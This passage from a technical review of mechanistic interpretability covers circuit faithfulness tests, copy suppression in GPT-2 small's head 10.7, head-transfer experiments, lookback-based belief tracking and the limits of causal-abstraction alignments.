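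- **Minimality.** Removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing a connection that the testers had added at random.

The indirect-object circuit failed all three tests. Two circuits compiled from RASP programs with Tracr passed all three, so the standard can be met, at least by networks built to a specification. An induction circuit in a small transformer passed the independence and minimality tests.

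The equivalence test is harsh because it counts how often the circuit does worse and ignores by how much. A circuit that falls 1% short on every prompt would fail. Failing the minimality test is more informative. Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of the circuit's connections with little effect on its faithfulness. This is compatible with the original minimality result, since Wang and colleagues tested whole heads and could choose a favourable setting for each one.

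The circuit did well in more lenient tests. It was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, though this comparison is less demanding than it sounds, because even a random circuit of that size will often miss a connection the task needs. Removing the circuit also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size.

Shi and colleagues found a result that counts against using removal to measure a circuit's quality. When they replaced activations with those from a prompt with different names, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This didn't happen with zero ablation, and they suspect an artefact of the dataset.

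### Does the circuit belong to this task?

All of these tests use only indirect-object prompts, so they can't show whether the same components matter just as much for other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026) examined this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* They studied six tasks, including naming the indirect object, in five models with two to four billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they used an automatic method to select the most important 10% of attention heads and MLP layers. A task's circuit consists of the components selected on at least half of its prompts.

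By this measure, the circuits are consistent. In the median case, the task's circuit covered 88.6% of the components selected for a single prompt, or 78.4% with a second selection method. But the circuits are barely specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did (5.4 points with the second method). The components in the indirect-object circuit but not in the other task's circuit had little effect when ablated separately.

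Circuits made of individual MLP neurons showed the reverse. Ablating a task's own neurons did 27 to 29 points more damage than ablating another task's, but the task's circuit covered only about 4% of the neurons selected for a given prompt. Ablating the neurons for the indirect-object task, however, left accuracy unchanged, probably because that task depends on moving names between positions, which only attention heads can do.

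It is uncertain how much of this carries over to the 26 heads in GPT-2 small. The circuits that Li and Subramani extracted contain many MLP layers, up to 98.5% of the components in one Gemma model, and an MLP layer is likely to be useful for almost any task. Wang and colleagues' circuit contains no MLP layers, but they had noticed that most of its name movers, backups and negative heads also affect predictions on repeated random tokens. Li and Subramani also cite an earlier finding that, in GPT-2 medium, this circuit shares 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about the colours of objects. So a head's role here is probably one use of a more general ability. The consistency result also concerns only which components recur. The connections between them can still differ from prompt to prompt, as in the prompt-specific circuits found with the tracing method ACC++.

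### Two heads are enough for a simpler version

Why does GPT-2 small need 26 heads for such a simple task? Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on this task alone. Each sequence contains a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them, and a marker after which the model must give the name that was not repeated. With six names, there are 60 possible sequences.

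A single layer with one head narrowed the answer down to the two names but couldn't choose between them. With two heads in that layer, accuracy was perfect. The first head attends to both of the original names and raises the logits of both. The second writes roughly the difference between the right name and the wrong one. If $r$ and $w$ are the directions for the right and wrong names, the sum is

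$$(r + w) + (r - w) = 2r$$

and the wrong name cancels. The fit is only approximate, because the second head's output also points partly towards the sum. Nothing here resembles the chain from duplicate-token heads through S-inhibition heads to name movers, which a single layer could not implement anyway.

Adhikari suggests that circuits in large pretrained models may be more complicated than the task requires because the same heads serve many purposes. That fits the evidence of reuse, but the comparison is uneven because the names always appear in the same places in the tiny task, whereas GPT-2 small handles 15 templates in both name orders and many other kinds of text. The model for the tiny task was also trained on all 60 sequences in every batch, so its perfect accuracy doesn't show that it can handle new names or arrangements.

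Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, which makes composition possible, and subtracted the first layer's output from the second head's query, key and value inputs, one at a time. Accuracy fell by about 100% for the query, 93% for the value and 27% for the key. The value therefore matters far more than the key here, although the paper's abstract describes the composition as mainly between queries and keys. Wang and colleagues also traced the main links in GPT-2 small through queries and values. The S-inhibition heads act on the name movers' queries, and the early heads act on the S-inhibition heads' values.

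## A single head described by one rule

In the indirect-object task, head 10.7 of GPT-2 small attends to "Mary", the right answer, and lowers the logit of that name. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) examined the same head on ordinary web text and concluded that one rule, which they call copy suppression, describes most of what it does there. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that token's probability.

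Take the prompt "All's fair in love and". Before layer 10, the model leans towards repeating "love". Head 10.7 finds the earlier "love" and writes against it, which leaves more probability for "war". As a specification:

| Part of the head | General rule | At "and" in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The token that the model currently predicts | "love" |
| Key | The token at each earlier position | "fair", "in", "love" and so on |
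| Value | A signal against that token | Against "love" |
| Output | Lower logit for the token it attends to | "love" becomes less likely |

The query entry for head 10.7 is unusual because it specifies a word that the model has not produced yet. A duplicate-token head at this position would use the current token, "and", as its query, so it would attend to any earlier "and".

A small change in logits can reverse the prediction. If "love" had a logit of 5, "war" had 4 and there were no other candidates, the model would give "love" a probability of 73%. Lowering the logit for "love" by 2 would instead give "war" a probability of 73%.

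McDougall and colleagues checked how often the head behaves like this by sampling from the 5% of completions where it had the greatest effect. These completions account for half of the head's total benefit to the model. In 80% of the sample, the head attended strongly to a token that the model was already predicting and pushed that token's logit down. One example is a sentence about "easy-to-guess Adobe passwords", where the model would otherwise repeat "Adobe" after "Adobe".

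### Evidence in the weights

GPT-2 small computes its logits with an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which assigns each token a direction in the residual stream. The further the stream points in that direction, the higher the token's logit. If the value entry is right, attending to a token should make the head write against that token's own direction. McDougall and colleagues checked this for the whole vocabulary by computing

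$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

where $W_E$ contains the token embeddings. They passed these through the first MLP layer because later parts of GPT-2 small often rely on that layer's output to identify a token. Each column of the result lists what the head adds to every logit when it attends to one particular token, so the diagonal entries should be strongly negative. For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative in its column, and for 98.86% it was in the lowest 5%. Many of the exceptions are words like "of" and "the", which a model has little reason to copy in the first place.

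The matching calculation for attention is

$$W_U\, W_{QK}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

Here the query is a token's unembedding direction, which represents the model predicting that token, and the key is a token in the text. For 95.72% of tokens, the predicted token's own key scored highest.

Simple matching of similar vectors could produce the same result, since GPT-2 small uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. McDougall and colleagues therefore also built the query from the current token's embedding. With that query, the median rank of the matching key dropped from first to about 80th. Head 3.0, one of the duplicate-token heads, showed the reverse pattern, with the matching key at a median rank of 2 when the query was the current token and in the thousands when it was the prediction. The weights therefore distinguish the two heads, even though both attend to an earlier copy of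 a token.

### Deleting everything except the rule

These calculations use idealised inputs, with one token in the query and one in the key. On real text, the residual stream holds much more. To measure how much of the head's real effect the rule covers, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else that the head does, in a procedure they call copy-suppression-preserving ablation:

1. They split the head's output at each position into one vector for every token it attends to, weighted by the head's real attention.
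2. They ranked those source tokens by how strongly the model was predicting them just before the head. For this they used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the network.
3. They kept the vectors from the top 5% of source tokens and replaced all the others with their averages over the dataset.
4. They projected each remaining vector onto the unembedding direction of its own source token, and kept only components that lower that token's logit.

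In the example, the vector from "love" survives, but only the part that pushes "love" down.

They then compared the model's predictions on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, with those of the intact model. Their measure was the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Let $\bar D_{\text{CSPA}}$ be the average divergence after this ablation, and $\bar D_{\text{MA}}$ the average after replacing the head's entire direct contribution to the logits with its mean. The score is

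$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\bar D_{\text{CSPA}}}{\bar D_{\text{MA}}}$$

The rule explained 76.9% of the effect of mean ablation, meaning that the rule-preserving ablation caused about 23% as much divergence. Restricting only the output gave a score of 81.1%, and restricting only the source tokens gave 95.2%. These two scores multiply to 77.2%, close to the measured score, so the losses compound almost independently, as they did for the induction heads. On the 1% of completions where mean ablation changed the predictions most, the rule explained 88.1%.

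The test covers only the head's direct effect on the logits. This is most of the head's effect, since ablating the direct path raised the loss by 0.0102 and ablating all the indirect paths raised it by 0.0016. Both increases are tiny compared with the model's total loss of about 3.03.

### What the 76.9% leaves open

The ablation uses the head's real attention weights and deletes the sources that the rule excludes. This is an easy test of the query entry because the rule doesn't have to produce an attention pattern. McDougall and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which they left the head's output alone but recomputed the attention score for each earlier token using only the part of the residual stream that lies along that token's unembedding direction. This recovered 25%.

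Some of the shortfall came from near matches. The head often suppresses a close relative of the token it attends to, such as "prison" when "prisons" appeared earlier. Letting the query use the directions of related words, and fitting a scale and an offset for each token in the vocabulary, raised the score to only 61%, even though this added many fitted parameters to a one-line rule.

The query entry is partly right. In the indirect-object task, adding more of the predicted name's unembedding direction to the query made the negative heads attend more to that name, so the prediction does influence their attention. But the query also contains something else that matters, which McDougall and colleagues have not identified.

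The score also depends on the metric. The rule explains 82% when measured by the net change in loss, but only 45% when measured by the absolute change on each token. Head 10.7 worsens the loss on almost as many completions as it improves, so errors can cancel in the net figure. KL divergence gives little weight to changes in tokens that were already improbable, which are exactly the changes the ablation discards.

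The score should also be compared with what a wrong rule would get. When McDougall and colleagues applied the same ablation to the other heads in the last three layers, head 10.7 scored highest, but many others scored above 50%. Head 10.7's margin over those heads is better evidence for copy suppression than how far its score is above zero.

### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues saw a surprisingly small drop after removing the name movers. This is an example of self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for the loss of an earlier one. Copy suppression produces self-repair automatically. For example, if a name mover adds 3 to the logit of "Mary" and a suppressing head subtracts 1 in response, removing the name mover also removes the suppression, so the logit falls by only 2. An experimenter who uses that drop to measure the name mover's contribution will underestimate it by a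 third.

McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later component $c$ adds to the logit difference before the name movers are ablated ($x_c$) and afterwards ($y_c$). Its share of the repair is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

The negative heads 10.7 and 11.10 together account for 39%. The backup heads contribute to the rest by a different mechanism. The name movers' output normally shifts the backup heads' attention away from the name. When that output is removed, the backup heads attend to the name and copy it.

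To show that the 39% comes from copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues replaced what the name movers send to the negative heads with activations from prompts about three unrelated names. The negative heads then attended almost equally to both names, so their preference for "Mary" depends on the name movers. However, the part of the name movers' output outside the unembedding direction of "Mary" contributed slightly more to head 10.7's preference than the part along it. The 39% is a sound measure of how much these two heads repair, but the account of how they detect the missing prediction has the same gap as the query test.

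The two negative heads also compensate for each other. Ablating head 10.7 leaves the token it would have suppressed strongly predicted, so head 11.10 suppresses that token more. Ablating either head alone therefore understates its effect.

### Copying before suppression in training

Copy suppression could have arisen to correct crude copying by earlier heads, or to keep the model from becoming overconfident. Removing head 10.7's direct effect turns GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, but this change in confidence could be a side effect. McDougall and colleagues suggested looking at models partway through training to see when such heads form.

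Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed the indirect-object task through the training of Pythia, a family of open models with many saved checkpoints. Early in training, the models got worse at the task. The 160-million-parameter model fell to 31.7% accuracy in choosing between the two names, well below chance, while its loss on general text kept improving. At that point some heads already copied the repeated name, but the head that suppresses it in the finished model put less than 1% of its attention on that name. Transplanting that head's final weights into the early model recovered 35% to 68% of the improvement that the rest of training would bring, depending on model size.

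The order fits the idea that suppression corrects earlier copying. But the head in Pythia lowers the *wrong* name, whereas head 10.7 lowers the name that the name movers favour. The transplant also doesn't show what the Pythia head's query depends on. Heads can look like copy suppressors without using a prediction. In the small models of *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), the suppressing head works in parallel with the copying head, so it can't receive the copying head's output.

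### From one task to many

Olsson and colleagues had noticed heads that attend like induction heads on repeated random tokens but lower the probability of the next token in the sequence. McDougall and colleagues found that heads with this behaviour also tend to suppress the indirect object, across several families of models. Such a head appears to deal with names when studied only on sentences about Mary and John, and with repeated sequences when studied only on random tokens. Copy suppression explains both behaviours without referring to either task.

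The rule carries over less well to other models. In the first version of their paper, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) repeated the attention calculation on GPT-2 medium, and the two heads that stood out most were among the three most negative on the indirect-object task. The later version reports that the Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters show weaker copy suppression and no clear division into positive and negative heads on that task.

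Results on retrieval heads, which fetch facts from long documents, support the same conclusion. In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues selected heads using one of eight fact-extraction tasks and ablated them on the others. Within a model, the damage spread broadly across tasks, but ablating these groups of heads did not consistently cause damage across the three models tested. This shows that the tasks share heads, though a head can matter to each task for a different reason.

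### Three jobs in one head

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for viewing a head's attention over a broad sample of text, and applies it to Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model. Two of the heads it examines came from earlier studies of narrow tasks.

One head was known for measuring the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. On broad text, it also attends from the end of a split word to its beginning (from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability") and from the last three digits of a year to the initial 1. The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours, which together covered most of the examples that Luger and colleagues looked at. Even the simple rule about years needed a correction. When they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, although the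 tokeniser splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way.

The other head picks the right option in multiple-choice questions, though none of its strongest examples were multiple-choice questions. It also takes part in sentiment classification and dialogue, where it appears to find and copy content that the model has marked as relevant. Its activations formed one continuous cloud, and Luger and colleagues' best guess is that it has a single, very general function. They could not state that function precisely enough to check it against new examples, so there is no specification to test yet.

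A third head follows a sharper rule. After a list of five cities "all in" some country, it attends from the country to the city that doesn't belong. Luger and colleagues generated 185 such sentences with one foreign city each, and in 98% of them the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any other city. The weights are consistent with this rule, since a country's query points away from the keys of its own cities (average cosine similarity −0.47) but is unrelated to those of foreign cities (+0.01).

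The rule is much harder to find in ordinary text. In one passage about Zambia, the head attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently irrelevant "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. Changing "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia" lowered the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, as the rule predicts. But other examples involve no places, or only places from one region. Unlike the 76.9% for head 10.7, the 98% comes from sentences written to fit the rule, so it doesn't estimate how much of the head's behaviour the rule covers.

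Luger and colleagues propose testing the line-width head directly by building three separate heads, one for each behaviour, and checking whether together they reproduce the original. Nobody has yet reported doing this.

### Moving a head's state to another prompt

A researcher who can't write down a rule may still claim that a head carries a certain piece of information, such as which operation a question asks for. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested how much the usual evidence for such claims is worth. The experiments used three models with seven to eight billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral) and five kinds of question: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. There were four tests:

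- **Necessity.** Set the head's output to zero and check that one kind of question suffers more than the others.
- **Decodability.** Train a simple classifier to read the kind of question or the requested operation from the head's activations.
- **Restoration.** Ablate the head, then put its original activations back at the prompt or at the answer, and measure how much of the damage this repairs.
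- **Transfer.** Take the head's activations from a question that asks for addition, insert them into a matched question that asks for subtraction, and check whether the model now adds.

The transfer test is an interchange intervention with extra controls. In one control, the inserted activations come from a differently worded question that asks for the same operation as the target. In another, they come from a question with the same answer but a different operation. If a control changes the scores as much as the real transfer does, the patch has transferred something other than the operation.

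In Qwen, head 0.0 looked like a good candidate for storing whether to add or subtract a length of time, but a substitution test did not support this. Ablating the five heads selected for clock times lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, against at most 0.486 on any other kind of question. For head 0.0 alone, restoring its activations at the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, and restoring them at the answer repaired only 6%. When Quirke moved the head's state from an addition question to a subtraction question, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, less than the 1.338 it rose in the same-operation control.

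No head that passed the restoration test at the prompt passed the transfer test:

| Model and questions | Head | Damage repaired at the prompt | Change in the other operation's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0.0 | 82% | +1.209 | Control moved more |
| Llama, digits | 0.5 | 100% | +0.001 | No effect |
| Llama, comparisons | 8.11 | 95% | −0.210 | Wrong direction |
| Llama, comparisons | 6.4 | 104% | −0.015 | Almost no effect |
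| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 102% | +0.001 | No effect |
| Mistral, comparisons | 8.1 | 95% | +0.126 | Control moved comparably |

The decoding results were especially weak evidence. Classifiers identified the kind of question from the selected heads with 76% to 93% accuracy, but randomly chosen heads from the same layers separated the kinds of question at least as well.

A failed transfer is harder to interpret, because the method might be unable to move an operation even when a head stores one. Quirke therefore tried the method on cases where something transferable was known to exist. In Qwen, inserting a known task vector into a prompt that didn't state the task raised the success rate from 27% to 80%. The same vector had no effect when the prompt asked for something else, as the prompts in the head tests do. In a tiny transformer trained to add and subtract, the method overrode the stated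 operation in only one of three training runs, raising the success rate from 4% to 94%. It did this by changing the residual stream instead of a head's output.

Quirke also ran the full set of controls on only roughly eight of the fifteen combinations of model and question type, with 25 questions per type, and did not calculate confidence intervals for most of the head transfers. The operation could also be spread over several heads or stored in MLP layers, in which case no single head could transfer it. Still, the results show that a head can be necessary, readable and restorable without being shown to carry the operation a researcher would name it after.

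## Belief tracking described with addresses, pointers and payloads

Quirke's head transfers failed, but a study of how language models track the beliefs of characters in a story reports successful swaps. One swap changes the model's answer to a word that is correct for neither prompt. The study starts from an algorithm with named variables rather than a list of heads, then searches for the token positions and layers that carry each variable. This approach is based on the theory of causal abstraction.

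### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues treat both the network and the algorithm meant to explain it as causal models. A causal model has a set of variables and, for each one, a mechanism that computes its value from the values of other variables. The network's variables are activations, while those of the algorithm, which they call the high-level model, are quantities a person can name.

An alignment connects the two by assigning each high-level variable its own set of activations and translating the values of those activations into values of the variable. It leaves the other activations unassigned. To test an alignment, the experimenter runs the algorithm on a base input but sets one variable to the value it would have on a source input, then does the same in the network with the activations aligned to that variable. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such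 interventions after which the algorithm and the network give the same output.

If the base and the source are always the same input, this is the share of ordinary inputs on which the algorithm and the network give the same output.

One of Geiger and colleagues' examples is a small network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, $a$ and $b$. It has three hidden units,

$$u = \max(a-b,\,0), \qquad v = \max(b-a,\,0), \qquad w = a+b$$

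and its output is $\tfrac{1}{2}(u+v+w)$. On the input (3, 5), the units are 0, 2 and 8, and the output is 5.

Two algorithms give the same answers. The first, "comparison", determines which number is larger and outputs it. The second, "gap", computes the difference between the numbers, adds it to their sum and halves the result. Each has one intermediate variable, which we can align with $u$ and $v$ together. Now keep (3, 5) as the base, so that $w$ stays at 8, and take $u$ and $v$ from various sources:

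| Source | $u$ and $v$ | Network's output | Comparison predicts | Gap predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 2) | 5, 0 | 6.5 | 3 | 6.5 |
| (2, 4) | 0, 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (1, 6) | 0, 5 | 6.5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| (6, 4) | 2, 0 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

On these four interventions, the comparison algorithm has an IIA of 25% and the gap algorithm has 100%, although both are always right on ordinary inputs. Geiger and colleagues derive the comparison algorithm from this network in three simplifying steps and present it as a valid abstraction. The table shows that it is not valid under interventions on its variable, because the network uses the size of the difference and not only its sign.

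### Stories about who saw what

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, applied this method to very short stories. In one of them, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The prompt includes a question about what one of them believes a container holds. The answer is "beer" for Bob and the bottle but "unknown" for Bob and the cup, because under the prompt's instructions characters know only about actions they performed or could observe. Some versions add sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", in which case Bob knows about the coffee.

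Prakash and colleagues created a dataset, CausalToM, because interchange interventions need pairs of stories that differ in one respect and still make sense. In one story from an existing benchmark, someone opens a gate and a flood follows. If the experimenter changes the story so that the gate stays closed, the flood no longer has a cause.

They studied three models that answered more than 80% of the questions correctly both with and without sentences about visibility. The main one, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, scored 92% with those sentences and 95% without them. The other two were Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. Most smaller models did much worse (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, scored 31% with the sentences and 72% without). Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories, drawn from those that the model answered correctly.

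### The lookback

The proposed algorithm relies on ordering IDs, which record whether a character, object or drink is the first or second of its kind in the story. Bob, the bottle and the beer are all "first", and Carla, the cup and the coffee are "second". An ordering ID doesn't depend on the word, so the first character has the same ID whether the name is Bob or David.

The other terms come from programming, where a pointer stores the address of some data and a program follows it to fetch the data. Prakash and colleagues use "lookback" for a mechanism in which the model copies one piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, stays at an earlier token beside the payload, which is information that may be useful later. The other copy, the pointer, moves to a later token. When the payload is needed, attention matches the pointer with the address and brings the payload forward.

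In terms of an attention head, the pointer enters through the query, the address through the key and the payload through the value. The algorithm uses two lookbacks in a row, and a third when the story specifies who can see whom:

| Lookback | Query (pointer) | Key (address) | Value (payload) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | Ordering IDs of the character and object in the question | Ordering IDs of the character and object that go with each drink | Ordering ID of the drink |
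| Answer | Ordering ID of the right drink | Ordering ID of each drink | The word for the drink |
| Visibility | An ID for the relation between the two characters | The same ID, at the sentence about visibility | Probably the ordering ID of the observed character |

Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains:

1. While processing the story, the model stores "first character, first object" and "first drink" at the token "beer". At "coffee", it stores "second character, second object" and "second drink".
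2. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so the pointer at the last token of the prompt is "second character, second object".
3. The binding lookback matches this pointer with the address at "coffee" and fetches "second drink".
4. "Second drink" now serves as a pointer itself. The answer lookback matches it with the ordering ID at "coffee" and fetches the word.

A model has to process the story before the question arrives, so it can't yet pick out the fact it will need. Prakash and colleagues suggest that training would favour such a scheme because labelling facts for later retrieval takes less computation than working out the answer to every possible question in advance.

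Induction heads also match a query with copied information in the key. But their query is the current token, while in a lookback the query and the key both contain copies of something from a third place. We can test for this difference by changing the original, which should change both copies together, so they should still match.

The published pseudocode doesn't cover questions like the one about Bob and the cup, where the pointer is "first character, second object" and matches neither address. A real attention head must still attend somewhere, so a complete specification would include where it attends in this case and how the model arrives at "unknown".

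### The answer changes to a drink from the wrong place

Prakash and colleagues first traced where information travels, without naming any variables. When the question is about Bob but the story mentions only David and Carla, the model answers "unknown". Inserting activations for "Bob" from a story that includes him changes the answer to "beer". They ran a series of such patches and found that information about the drink moves in later layers directly from the drink's token to the last token. Information about the character and the object first moves to where the question mentions them again.

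They then tested the variables, starting with the answer lookback, which is the last step and therefore the easiest to check. Suppose the original question is again about Carla's cup, so the right answer is "coffee". In the second story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. The experimenters take the residual stream from the second story at the prompt's last token, a colon, and insert it into the run on the original.

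If the patched activation already contains the word "tea", the model should answer "tea". If it contains only the pointer "first drink", the model should follow the pointer in the original story and answer "beer". The patch consistently changed the answer to "beer" from layer 34 to layer 52, and changed it to "tea" in all 80 cases after layer 56. The lookup therefore seems to take place between layers 52 and 56.

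The change to "beer" is the most informative result in the study. "Beer" doesn't appear in the second story, so the patch can't have carried the word over, and it isn't the answer to the original question either. However, the original story contains only two drinks, so a patch that just stopped the model from retrieving "coffee" could also have left "beer" as the natural alternative. This explanation is less plausible for a story with three characters, objects and drinks. Prakash and colleagues ran the experiments on such stories in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with no sentences about visibility, and report the same mechanism.

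### Working back to the binding step

Two further experiments on Llama-3-70B-Instruct concern the story tokens. In both, the specification predicts that "coffee" will change to "beer":

| Tokens patched | What the patch should change | Layers where the prediction held |
|---|---|---|
| Both drinks | Addresses and payloads of the binding lookback | 33 to 38 |
| Characters and objects, with the drinks held fixed | The source of the pointer, but not the addresses | 20 to 34 |

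The first experiment uses a second story with the same two sentences in the opposite order. The experimenters replace the activation at "beer" with the one at "beer" from the reordered story, and do the same for "coffee". The words are identical, so only information about their place in the story can change. "Beer" now has the address "second character, second object", which the pointer for Carla and the cup matches, so the answer becomes "beer".

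In the second experiment, the other story reverses the order of the characters and objects and uses new drinks. The experimenters transfer only the activations of the characters and objects, and freeze the activations at the drinks. The addresses therefore stay the same, but the pointer built from the question changes to "first character, first object", which now leads to "beer".

Without the freeze, pointers and addresses change together. They should still match, so the answer should stay "coffee", and the experimenters saw no high rate of "beer". This control supports the claim that the model makes two copies of the same information. The result would not follow from a specification in which the question's tokens receive the ordering IDs but the drinks don't.

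Finally, Prakash and colleagues traced the pointer through the question. Swapping the ordering ID at either the queried character or the queried object could change the answer from "unknown" to the name of a drink. Copies of both IDs reach the last token by layer 34.

These experiments test what each token's residual stream carries, but none of them patches the query, key or value of a particular head, so the evidence about heads is correlational. Prakash and colleagues measured how strongly each head's query weights read from the part of the stream that carries the answer pointer, and how strongly its value weights read from the part that carries the payload. Heads in later layers scored highest, as the specification would suggest. Finding which features in a head's query and key produce the match requires a different method.

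It is also debatable how much of this mechanism concerns belief. When the story has no sentences about visibility, the model only has to check whether the character and the object appeared together, then retrieve the drink that went with them. The results support an account of how the model binds character, object and drink, an ability it would need for many tasks.

### When one character can see the other

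For stories with visibility sentences, the experimenters used pairs in which one character can observe the other in the second story but not in the original. The answer to the original story is "unknown", and a successful patch should change it to the drink that the character would have seen.

Patching the visibility sentence worked from layer 10 to layer 23. Patching the tokens of the question and the answer prompt worked only after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, neither patch worked on its own. Patching both at once worked from layer 10 onwards.

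Prakash and colleagues attribute the gap to a mismatch. In those layers, the visibility sentence holds the address and the later tokens hold the pointer, so changing only one prevents a match. But the gap could also arise without a pointer. If the model copied the information forward over several layers, patching either end alone could be insufficient midway through the transfer, and patching both would close the gap. This lookback has no result like the change from "coffee" to "beer", where the pointer and the payload lead to different answers.

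The payload's exact contents are also uncertain. When the experimenters stopped the visibility sentence from attending to earlier sentences, the results suggested that this sentence collects information about the observed character, probably the ordering ID. The stories had only two characters, too few to identify the payload exactly. A larger test wasn't possible because none of the three models reliably solved stories with three characters and visibility sentences.

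### Learned alignments

Swapping a whole residual vector can't show that a variable has its own part of the activation, and neither can swapping whole S-inhibition outputs. To test this, the experimenter must swap only part of the vector, and that part may be spread over many neurons.

The usual solution is an invertible map $\phi$ that rewrites the activation in new coordinates. The experimenter swaps the coordinates assigned to the variable, then maps back with $\phi^{-1}$. Distributed alignment search uses a rotation for $\phi$ and trains it by gradient descent to make the network's outputs after a swap match those the algorithm predicts.

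Prakash and colleagues used a related method. They collected activations from 500 examples and computed their singular vectors, which are perpendicular directions that together describe how the activations vary. They then trained a mask to keep some of these directions and discard the rest, with a penalty for keeping many. If $P$ is the projection onto the directions kept, $h_o$ the activation on the original story and $h_c$ the activation on the second one, the patched activation is

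$$h_{\text{new}} = P h_c + (I - P)\, h_o$$

For the pointer and payload of the answer lookback, swapping only this subspace had the same effect as swapping the whole vector.

The subspaces seem to be specific to one kind of text. When the team repeated some of the tests on BigToM, the benchmark that includes the flood story, the answer pointer appeared in nearly the same layers (33 to 51) and again seemed to carry the ordering ID of the right answer, but in a significantly different subspace. A specification can therefore name the right variable in both datasets even though the directions learned on one don't apply to the other.

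A more general weakness of learned alignments is that they are trained to match the output that the algorithm predicts, so a good score might reflect that training more than how the network works.

### With enough freedom, any algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if $\phi$ can be any invertible map, then any algorithm for a task can be perfectly aligned with any network that solves the task. The theorem has further conditions, which they consider reasonable in practice:

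- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to every variable of the algorithm.

Roughly, the second condition lets an elaborate map recover the whole input from the activation, compute the algorithm's variables from that input and store them in the chosen coordinates. The third condition lets the map turn any combination of swapped coordinates into an activation that makes the network give the required output.

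For example, in the network that finds the larger of two numbers, the comparison algorithm wrongly predicted an output of 3 for base (3, 5) and source (7, 2). An unrestricted map could make this prediction correct by sending the swapped coordinates to the hidden activation (0, 0, 6), for which the network does output 3. The map would have computed the answer, although the network never compares the numbers in that way.

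Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. One task gives a small network two pairs of objects, and the network should answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the algorithm's intermediate variables were much harder to find in the network's third layer than in earlier layers, but with non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The conclusion about where the variables are therefore depended on the type of map. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even in a network with random weights.

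For the indirect-object task, the algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the name before the gap is the first or second mentioned. The networks were Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps reached 100% IIA in models with random weights, which can't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect accuracy at every earlier step.

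These results show that a high IIA is not sufficient evidence, but flexible maps have limits. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues compare the map in the proof to extreme overfitting. When they trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. In the task with pairs of objects, a third algorithm stayed near 50% with every type of map, which they attribute to the trained maps' limited capacity.

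Restricting $\phi$ to linear maps also helps. In the largest Pythia model, linear accuracy rose with the model's own ability, as expected if the map were capturing something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitive but can't justify it formally, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself. They recommend linear maps when researchers have reason to believe the variables are linearly encoded. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do so.

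This objection applies less to the belief-tracking study than to most. Its learned subspaces are linear, and its main experiments also work with whole residual vectors, which require no trained map.

### A swap through an inactive pathway

The second objection applies even to a single linear direction. To patch along a direction $v$ of length one, the experimenter changes how far the activation points along $v$ and leaves the rest alone:

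$$h_{\text{new}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\, v$$

Here $h$ is the original activation and $h'$ is the activation on the other input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this patch can change the output exactly as a specification predicts, but through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

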